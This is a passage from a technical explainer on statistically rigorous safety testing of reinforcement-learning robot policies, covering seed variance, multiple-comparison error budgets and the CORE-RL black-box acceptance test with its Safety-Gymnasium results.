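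The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of policies. Twelve policies form 66 pairs, and dividing a 5 percent chance of error equally among them leaves less than 0.08 percent for each. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) partly relaxes these limits. It starts by giving each pair a share of the permitted error, then reassigns that share to the remaining pairs once there is enough evidence to decide the first. The evaluator can also run more trials on policies that are hard to tell apart, and stop at any time with a partial ranking.

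Simulation results can guide the initial shares. If the simulator is wrong, the method needs more trials on the real robot, but the limit on wrong rankings still holds. Badithela and colleagues report up to 50 percent fewer trials than other rigorous methods. They also note that robotics papers usually compare averages over only 20 to 30 trials, so a few lucky runs can reverse the ranking. Their method accepts any bounded score, so an evaluator could rank policies by how often their runs stay safe.

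### Training seeds

A verdict applies to one trained network. The random number generator's seed determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting parameters, so a different seed produces a different policy, which may be more or less safe.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and colleagues trained five algorithms on six simulated tasks, changing only the random seed. The learning curves from different seeds did not overlap. In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues found that with five training runs per task, a change that only added random noise appeared to help in about half of all comparisons.

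Recent work has the same problem. Tomilin and colleagues trained each safe method with 20 seeds. With three seeds, the methods' ranges overlapped for most of training and their order was unclear. The width of the confidence interval, averaged over tasks, fell from about 90 percent with two seeds to 40 percent with three and 22 percent with five. With ten seeds, the width ranged from about 5 percent on the easiest tasks to 30 percent on the hardest. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports that even reruns with identical settings can diverge substantially on one of its tasks.

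Clement, Farsang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, report results for a robot arm reaching into a shelf. One type of network, without a safety filter, succeeded in 76.0 percent of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points between trained policies. Another type averaged 91.3 percent, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points.

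Pooling episodes across seeds hides such differences. Suppose ten policies run for 1,000 episodes each, and nine never fail while the tenth fails in half of its episodes. The pooled failure rate is 5 percent, although no policy fails at that rate. For this reason, Yun and colleagues also report the lowest safety rate among their ten seeds. If an evaluator tests ten policies trained with the same algorithm and correctly finds them all safe, the evaluator can conclude with 95 percent confidence that at most 26 percent of the algorithm's training runs produce an unsafe policy. The 10,000 episodes do not lower this bound, because they come from only ten training runs.

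### Choosing the best of many

The saved version of a policy with the best record usually owes that record partly to luck, so it needs to be tested on new episodes. Yun and colleagues chose one version per seed using ten episodes, then tested it on 1,000 separate ones. Ten episodes are too few to screen out unsafe versions reliably, since a version that fails 10 percent of the time has a 35 percent chance of completing all ten without a failure. But choosing a poor version doesn't bias the final estimate, which excludes the episodes used for selection.

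Testing a policy on fresh simulator runs corrects for lucky results but not for errors in the simulator. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that when an evaluation model has a systematic error, splitting the data does not remove it. This applies to simulators, which are also evaluation models. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, a search over many policies will tend to favour those that depend on the extra grip, and those policies will do well again in a second batch of runs in the same simulator.

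The problem returns whenever a team updates a deployed policy. If each new version passes a test with a 5 percent error rate, the sum of the error rates reaches 100 percent after 20 tests and no longer guarantees anything. Tangri and Calliess fix a total error rate for the lifetime of the system, 7.5 percent in their experiments, and spread it over an unlimited series of tests. In the simplest schedule, the first test gets half of the total, the second a sixth, the third a twelfth, and so on. These shares never add up to more than the total, however many tests the team runs. Their method, Dejavu, also passes on the share of a successful test to later ones.

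Dejavu tests a new policy before it acts in the real environment. It uses recordings of the current policy, weighted by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions. The new policy must not have been trained or chosen with those recordings. On three simulated tasks with 20 seeds each, Dejavu stayed within its lifetime error rate. An older method with a similar test was also safe but hardly improved on its starting policy. CPO, which trained directly in the target environment without such a test, often exceeded the cost limit.

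"Safe" here means that the expected discounted cost is below a limit, so the results don't apply directly to the safety probability. The proof also assumes that no weight exceeds a known maximum. If one does, the method reduces it to that maximum, which can make the new policy look safer than it is.

### An acceptance test for black-box policies

CORE-RL, which GS and colleagues published in October 2026, applies many of these rules to policies from outside vendors. The customer can send a state to the policy and receive an action, but cannot see the network, training data or reward. The test runs the policy for 10,000 episodes in each setting. An episode counts as a failure if the policy does not complete the task or the total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. The policy passes a setting if the upper Clopper–Pearson bound on this combined failure probability is at most 5 percent.

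GS and colleagues used three Safety-Gymnasium tasks: the velocity task for the Ant, and two in which a wheeled robot (Car) or a simpler one (Point) has to reach a goal among hazards. For each task, they trained one policy with each of four algorithms, using a single seed. The results without added noise were:

| Task | Policy | Task failed | Cost over budget | Either | Upper bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
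| Ant | PPO | 15.6% | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.3% | Rejected |
| Ant | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 79.7% | 80.9% | 81.8% | Rejected |
| Ant | TRPO | 1.5% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Rejected |
| Ant | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Accepted |
| Car | PPO | 0.0% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 20.4% | Rejected |
| Car | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Rejected |
| Car | TRPO | 0.0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Rejected |
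| Car | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Rejected |
| Point | PPO | 0.0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Rejected |
| Point | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 8.4% | Rejected |
| Point | TRPO | 0.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 13.1% | Rejected |
| Point | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Accepted |

Two of the 12 policies passed. Nine of the ten rejected policies would also fail a three-way test, because even the lower bound on their combined failure rate is above 5 percent. The tenth, the TRPO-Lagrangian policy for the Car, has an observed rate below the limit and an upper bound just above it, so the correct verdict is "undecided".

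That result also depends on how many settings the test covers. The 90 percent confidence level applies to all nine settings together, so each one is allowed an error rate of only 1.1 percent. If the noise-free setting had been the only one tested, the upper bound would have been about 4.9 percent and the policy would have passed. Both analyses are valid, but the evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the data.

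Combining the two kinds of failure prevents a policy from passing by doing nothing. The mountain car that stayed in the valley, for example, would pass a test of safety alone. So would all four Ant policies that GS and colleagues tested with noise added to the robot's observations. None exceeded the cost budget in any episode, but they failed the task in 59 to 94 percent of episodes. The robot stayed under the speed limit because it could hardly move. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy's average reward fell from 2,863 to about −50.

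A combined rejection doesn't show whether a policy is unsafe, fails to finish its task, or both. Three of the ten rejected policies would meet the 5 percent limit if only safety counted: both Lagrangian policies for the Car and the PPO-Lagrangian policy for the Point. Most failures of the Car's PPO-Lagrangian policy are unfinished tasks, while the plain PPO policy always finishes but exceeds the cost budget in a fifth of episodes. An engineer would repair these two policies in opposite ways, and a customer might accept the first where a stalled robot harms nobody. GS and colleagues publish the separate rates, so only the final decision omits this information. Separate verdicts on usefulness and safety would include it, but the permitted error would have to be split between them.

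A pass is also weaker than the term "safe policy" suggests. The budget of 100 allows many unsafe steps in an episode, and the accepted Ant policy had an average cost of 29.7 per episode. Its probability of never entering the unsafe set is therefore unknown and may be very low. The budget was four times the training limit of 25. When GS and colleagues lowered it to that limit, the average upper bound for this policy across nine noise settings rose from 3 percent to 80 percent.

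### Verdicts for a limited range

CORE-RL repeats the test under different conditions to find those in which a policy can operate, which engineers call its operational design domain. It adds noise to the observations, the actions or both, at three levels each, which gives nine combinations. GS and colleagues used Gaussian noise, uniform noise and small deliberate disturbances. For the Car, they also changed the mass and friction, drew new physical parameters for each episode, delayed the actions by up to five steps, and altered the layout.

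The accepted Point policy tolerated action noise of 0.10 of the permitted range, with a failure rate of 3.0 percent. Observation noise of 0.05 raised the rate to 39 percent. For the accepted Ant policy, the same observation noise raised it from 0.8 to 92 percent. Both policies passed without noise, so a policy with a valid certificate could fail most of the time for a customer whose sensors are slightly worse than the simulator's.

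The Ant policy failed in 3.1 percent of episodes when deliberate disturbances to its observations were limited to 0.06, compared with 91 percent under uniform noise of 0.05. A worst-case disturbance should do at least as much damage as a random one of the same size, so the two scales probably use different units, or the attack fell far short of the worst case. Either way, the deliberate test is weak evidence that the policy is robust.

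A map of passes and failures can contain patterns that are due to chance. The Car's TRPO-Lagrangian policy was rejected without noise, at 4.6 percent, but accepted with Gaussian action noise of 0.05 and 0.10, at 4.4 percent both times. These differences are smaller than the sampling error, so they are not evidence that adding noise makes the policy safer. GS and colleagues also describe this policy as unreliable when its actions are delayed, but in their own results it passed in seven of 12 settings with different delays and noise levels. It passed in all six with a delay of two or five steps and in none of the three without a delay.

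Results at tested settings also don't establish that a policy is safe at the settings between them. GS and colleagues labelled two changes to the Car's layout "mild" and "hard". The TRPO-Lagrangian policy failed in 18.9 percent of episodes with the mild change and 15.8 percent with the hard one. For plain PPO, the rates were 91 and 68 percent. Both policies failed more often with the mild change, so a policy that passes a hard setting may still fail an easier one. Judging a policy over a continuous range of settings requires either tests that sample the whole range or an argument about how fast the failure probability can change within it.

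A safety verdict also applies only to particular starting states and horizons. The policy in the four-state example meets the 5 percent limit over ten steps only from state 0, and even from there it exceeds the limit once the horizon reaches 15 steps. The verdict therefore does not apply if an operator restarts the system from a leaning position or runs it for 15 steps instead of ten.

Proofs also hold only under certain conditions. Clement and colleagues prove that, if measurements are exact, their safety filter keeps a controller within its constraints whatever the network proposes. They observed no violations with the filter, compared with violations in 0.6 to 7.0 percent of episodes without it. In a separate test on the robot arm, they added errors of up to one milliradian (about a twentieth of a degree) to the measured joint angles and one milliradian per second to the joint speeds.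 The success rate of a standard controller that solves an optimization problem at every step fell from 100 to 51 percent. The learned policy, without the filter, kept its success rate of 91.3 percent with errors ten times larger. Clement and colleagues state that this result does not extend the filter's guarantee to noisy measurements.
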